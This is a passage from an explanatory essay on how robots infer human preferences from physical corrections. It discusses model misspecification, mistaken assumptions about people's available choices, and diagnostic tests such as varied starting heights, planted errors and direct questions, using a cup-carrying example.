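By this test, a wrong value of β in the basic Boltzmann model is harmless, because changing β affects behaviour in the same way as scaling the reward. Ignoring effort can do harm because it changes the ranking of heights. For example, when someone with Ben's effort weight corrects a cup from 40 cm, they behave like a person who doesn't mind effort and whose ideal height is 0.8 times the corrector's ideal plus 8 cm, so an ideal of 20 cm looks like 24 cm. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate conclude that even very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the reward. This doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues'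 bound, which applies only under their conditions, but it is a reason to check those conditions before relying on the bound.

Irrational choices can also help a learner that models them correctly. Hong and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Chan, Critch and Dragan, *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference*, which showed that knowing a person's type of irrationality can make reward inference more accurate than it would be with an optimal person. This could happen when a person chooses between carrying the cup at 20 cm and 25 cm. An optimal person who prefers 20 cm chooses it every time, however much the difference matters. A person who follows the Boltzmann model with β at 0.04 chooses 20 cm about 73 per cent of the time if the difference is worth 25 units, and about 95 per cent of the time if it is worth 75. How often they make mistakes indicates how strong their preference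 is, which the robot needs to know if a lower cup means a slower trip. The robot must know β to infer this, because a more careless person with a stronger preference could make mistakes just as often.

### Misjudging what the person could have done

A correction is a choice, so its meaning depends on what else the person could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they didn't notice a cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like fancy packaging.

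Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes across grids containing lava. They varied which routes the person could choose and which ones the robot assumed were available, then measured how much reward the robot lost compared with one given the person's real options. The median loss was zero for every kind of error, but the averages differed widely. When the robot's assumed options included all the real ones plus a better one the person couldn't choose, it lost 0.23 on average. When they included a better option but also left out some real ones, the average loss was 2.06, and the worst case was nearly 25.

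In the worst cases, the robot learns the opposite of what the person wants, because they chose the option they like least among those the robot assumes they had. Suppose someone wants a cup to be low but has only a button that lowers it from 40 cm to 38 cm. If the robot assumes they chose among 38, 30 and 20 cm, and leaves out the option of keeping the cup at 40 cm, it will infer that they want the cup as high as possible.

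Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming the person has too many options and check unlikely choices with them. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend assuming too few. In their example, a person with limited control of a robot arm can't help spilling some coffee. A robot that assumes they could have kept the cup upright infers that they wanted to spill it. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, if a person always picks their best option, assuming too many options can make the robot certain of the wrong reward, while assuming too few means, at worst, that it learns nothing.

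The two papers' results on confidence also differ. In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, robots that assumed the person had too many options tended to be less confident than they should have been, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey prove that such robots are overconfident. This may be because the proof assumes perfectly reliable choices, while the simulated robots allowed for noise. The papers' recommendations also have different aims, since Freedman and colleagues looked mainly at average losses over randomly generated sets of options and Jonnavittula and Losey looked at the worst case.

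For corrections, the second recommendation seems safer. Suppose a seated person wants the cup at 20 cm but can't push it below 24 cm. A robot that thinks they could reach any height concludes that 24 cm is their ideal. A robot that considers only the heights before and after the push infers that the ideal is below 32 cm, which is vague but true. The same reasoning applies to attention. Someone in another room can only stay silent. A robot that assumes they could have corrected it will take their silence as approval, while a robot that doesn't assume this will learn nothing from it.

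Waiting for people to reveal the limits of what they can do takes too long, because they are trying to show what they want and so rarely show the worst they can do. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that a fairly reliable person who can either tilt a mug or flip it over has at most a 29 per cent chance of flipping it even once in 50 demonstrations. Their method instead compares each demonstration with noisier and simpler versions of it, assuming the person could at least have done those.

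### Tests that could separate the causes

A robot can get the evidence it lacks by changing the situation or by asking. The next table shows how Ana, Ben and Cleo would respond to five such tests. Each height is where that person's first push ends.

| Test | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 50 cm | 24 cm | 26 cm | 27.3 cm |
| Start at 10 cm | 24 cm | 18 cm | no correction |
| Start at 40 cm with an arm half as stiff | 24 cm | 21.2 cm | 18.7 cm |
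| Ask whether 18 cm is better than 24 cm | no | yes | yes |
| Ask whether 14 cm is better than 20 cm | no | no | yes |

**Varied starts** need no new equipment or explanation, but the robot has to behave worse on purpose. Starting higher separates the three by only a few centimetres, so if their pushes are noisy, the robot would need many corrections to tell them apart. Starting lower separates them more clearly, but Cleo corrects nothing between about 7.3 and 24.7 cm, so to get a correction from below, the robot would have to carry the cup at, say, 4 cm, where it might hit something on the table. People may also change their standards if the robot keeps changing its behaviour, and the learner would then be measuring their response to the test.

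**Varying the effort** of a correction shows whether people stopped because pushing was hard. If the arm's stiffness is the only source of effort, halving it divides the effort weight by four, and Ben and Cleo then push closer to their ideals. Ana would still stop at 24 cm, but so would Eve, whose standard doesn't depend on the arm. The robot could also reduce the fixed effort of stepping in, for instance by giving people a remote control so they don't have to walk over. If Ben then corrected the cup at 24 cm, his earlier silence was probably due to that effort. The main risk is that a softer arm gives people less sense of where the robot is heading and makes accidental movements more likely, and those would add errors to the corrections.

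**Planted errors** test attention. The robot does something that anyone watching would correct, such as raising an empty cup to 60 cm, and checks whether the person reacts. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the person is absent, and that an attentive person corrects the planted error 95 per cent of the time. If nobody corrects it, the chance that the person is absent rises to 69 per cent, and the learner should largely ignore silence around that time. If the person corrects it, they were paying attention at that moment, but perhaps not a minute later. Noticing a cup at 60 cm also doesn't show that they could tell 20 cm from 24 cm.

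A planted error is hard to make both harmless and worth correcting. People may not bother to correct an error with an empty cup, and the robot would then mistake an attentive person for an absent one. Frequent planted errors would use up people's patience and make the robot look less competent than it is, which could change when they step in, as a robot's success rate seems to have done in the shape-placing study. People should also know that the robot sometimes makes mistakes on purpose, although telling them may make them more watchful.

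Direct questions are the easiest way to separate Ana, Ben and Cleo, since two comparisons are enough. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, one advantage of interactive feedback over demonstrations is that active queries can distinguish preferences from irrelevant noise. A spoken answer takes less effort than a push and doesn't depend on how stiff the arm is or how far away the person is sitting. An open question can also reveal something the robot has no feature for, such as a worry about the carpet.

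Answers are still behaviour, so a learner that uses them has to assume that people know what they want and say so. This seems safer than assuming that they push until the cup is exactly right, but it can fail. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Someone who has never thought about the height of a cup may agree with whatever the robot proposes, so the robot should sometimes offer the higher option first and sometimes the lower. Questions also interrupt people, and a task with ten features could require many of them. The robot could ask only when the remaining explanations would lead it to act differently. If it would carry the cup at 20 cm either way, it doesn't need to find out whether Ben is silent because correcting it takes effort or because he is absent.
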